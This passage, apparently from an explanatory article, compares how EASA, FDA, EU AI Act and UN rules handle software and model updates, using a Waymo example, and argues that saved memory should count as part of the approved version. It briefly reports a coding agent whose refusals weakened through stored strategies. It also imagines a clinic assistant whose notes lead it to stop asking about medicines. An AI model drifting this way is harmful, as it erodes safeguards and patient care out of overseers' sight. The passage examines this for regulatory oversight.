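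The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not apply when a new version installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

US regulators do not approve vehicle types in advance, so Waymo needed no permission for the August 2025 software release after which its cars passed stopped school buses. A rule like the UN's would have required the company to ask whether its new traffic predictions affected other functions. The question might have prompted a useful test, but Waymo's engineers did not find the interaction until October, so in August they could have answered no in good faith.

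### Speed, evidence and gaps

| | How soon an update can reach users | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model (EASA) | after approval of the change | tests and development records for that exact model | changes in the world between updates |
| Change plan (FDA) | as soon as it passes the agreed tests, if the plan covers it | a protocol the FDA has reviewed, then the maker's own tests | side effects outside the tests |
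| Substantial modification (AI Act) | at once, if the provider judges that no new assessment is needed | the provider's documentation and assessment | effects the provider has not noticed |
| Update management (UN) | at once, if no approved function is affected | an audit of the process and a record of each update | interactions the manufacturer did not foresee |

Even under an FDA plan, a developer could release a checkpoint every five hours only if all the tests were automatic. A test that needed eight nurses and five cardiologists would take more than five hours to organise. The AI Act and the UN rules allow the fastest releases, but do so by relying on the company's own judgement of each change.

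None of the four deals well with changes in context or memory. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant with frozen weights that saves notes whenever staff correct it. Over six months, the notes lead it to stop asking patients about other medicines. The maker has no new checkpoint to submit for approval and no software package to record under the UN rules. An FDA plan would help only if the maker had listed the notes as a change to the device.

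The AI Act's definition is broader because it refers to a change in the system rather than the model. Harmful notes could therefore count as a substantial modification, but someone would first have to notice their effect. Stored strategies weakened the earlier coding agent's refusals, but comparing its weights would have shown no change.

Regulators could close much of this gap by treating the memory as part of the approved version. The maker would have to specify what the memory may contain, test the system with realistic contents, and keep dated copies of the memory so that investigators could reconstruct the system's state. Approval would lapse if the memory went beyond those limits, as it would if someone replaced the weights.
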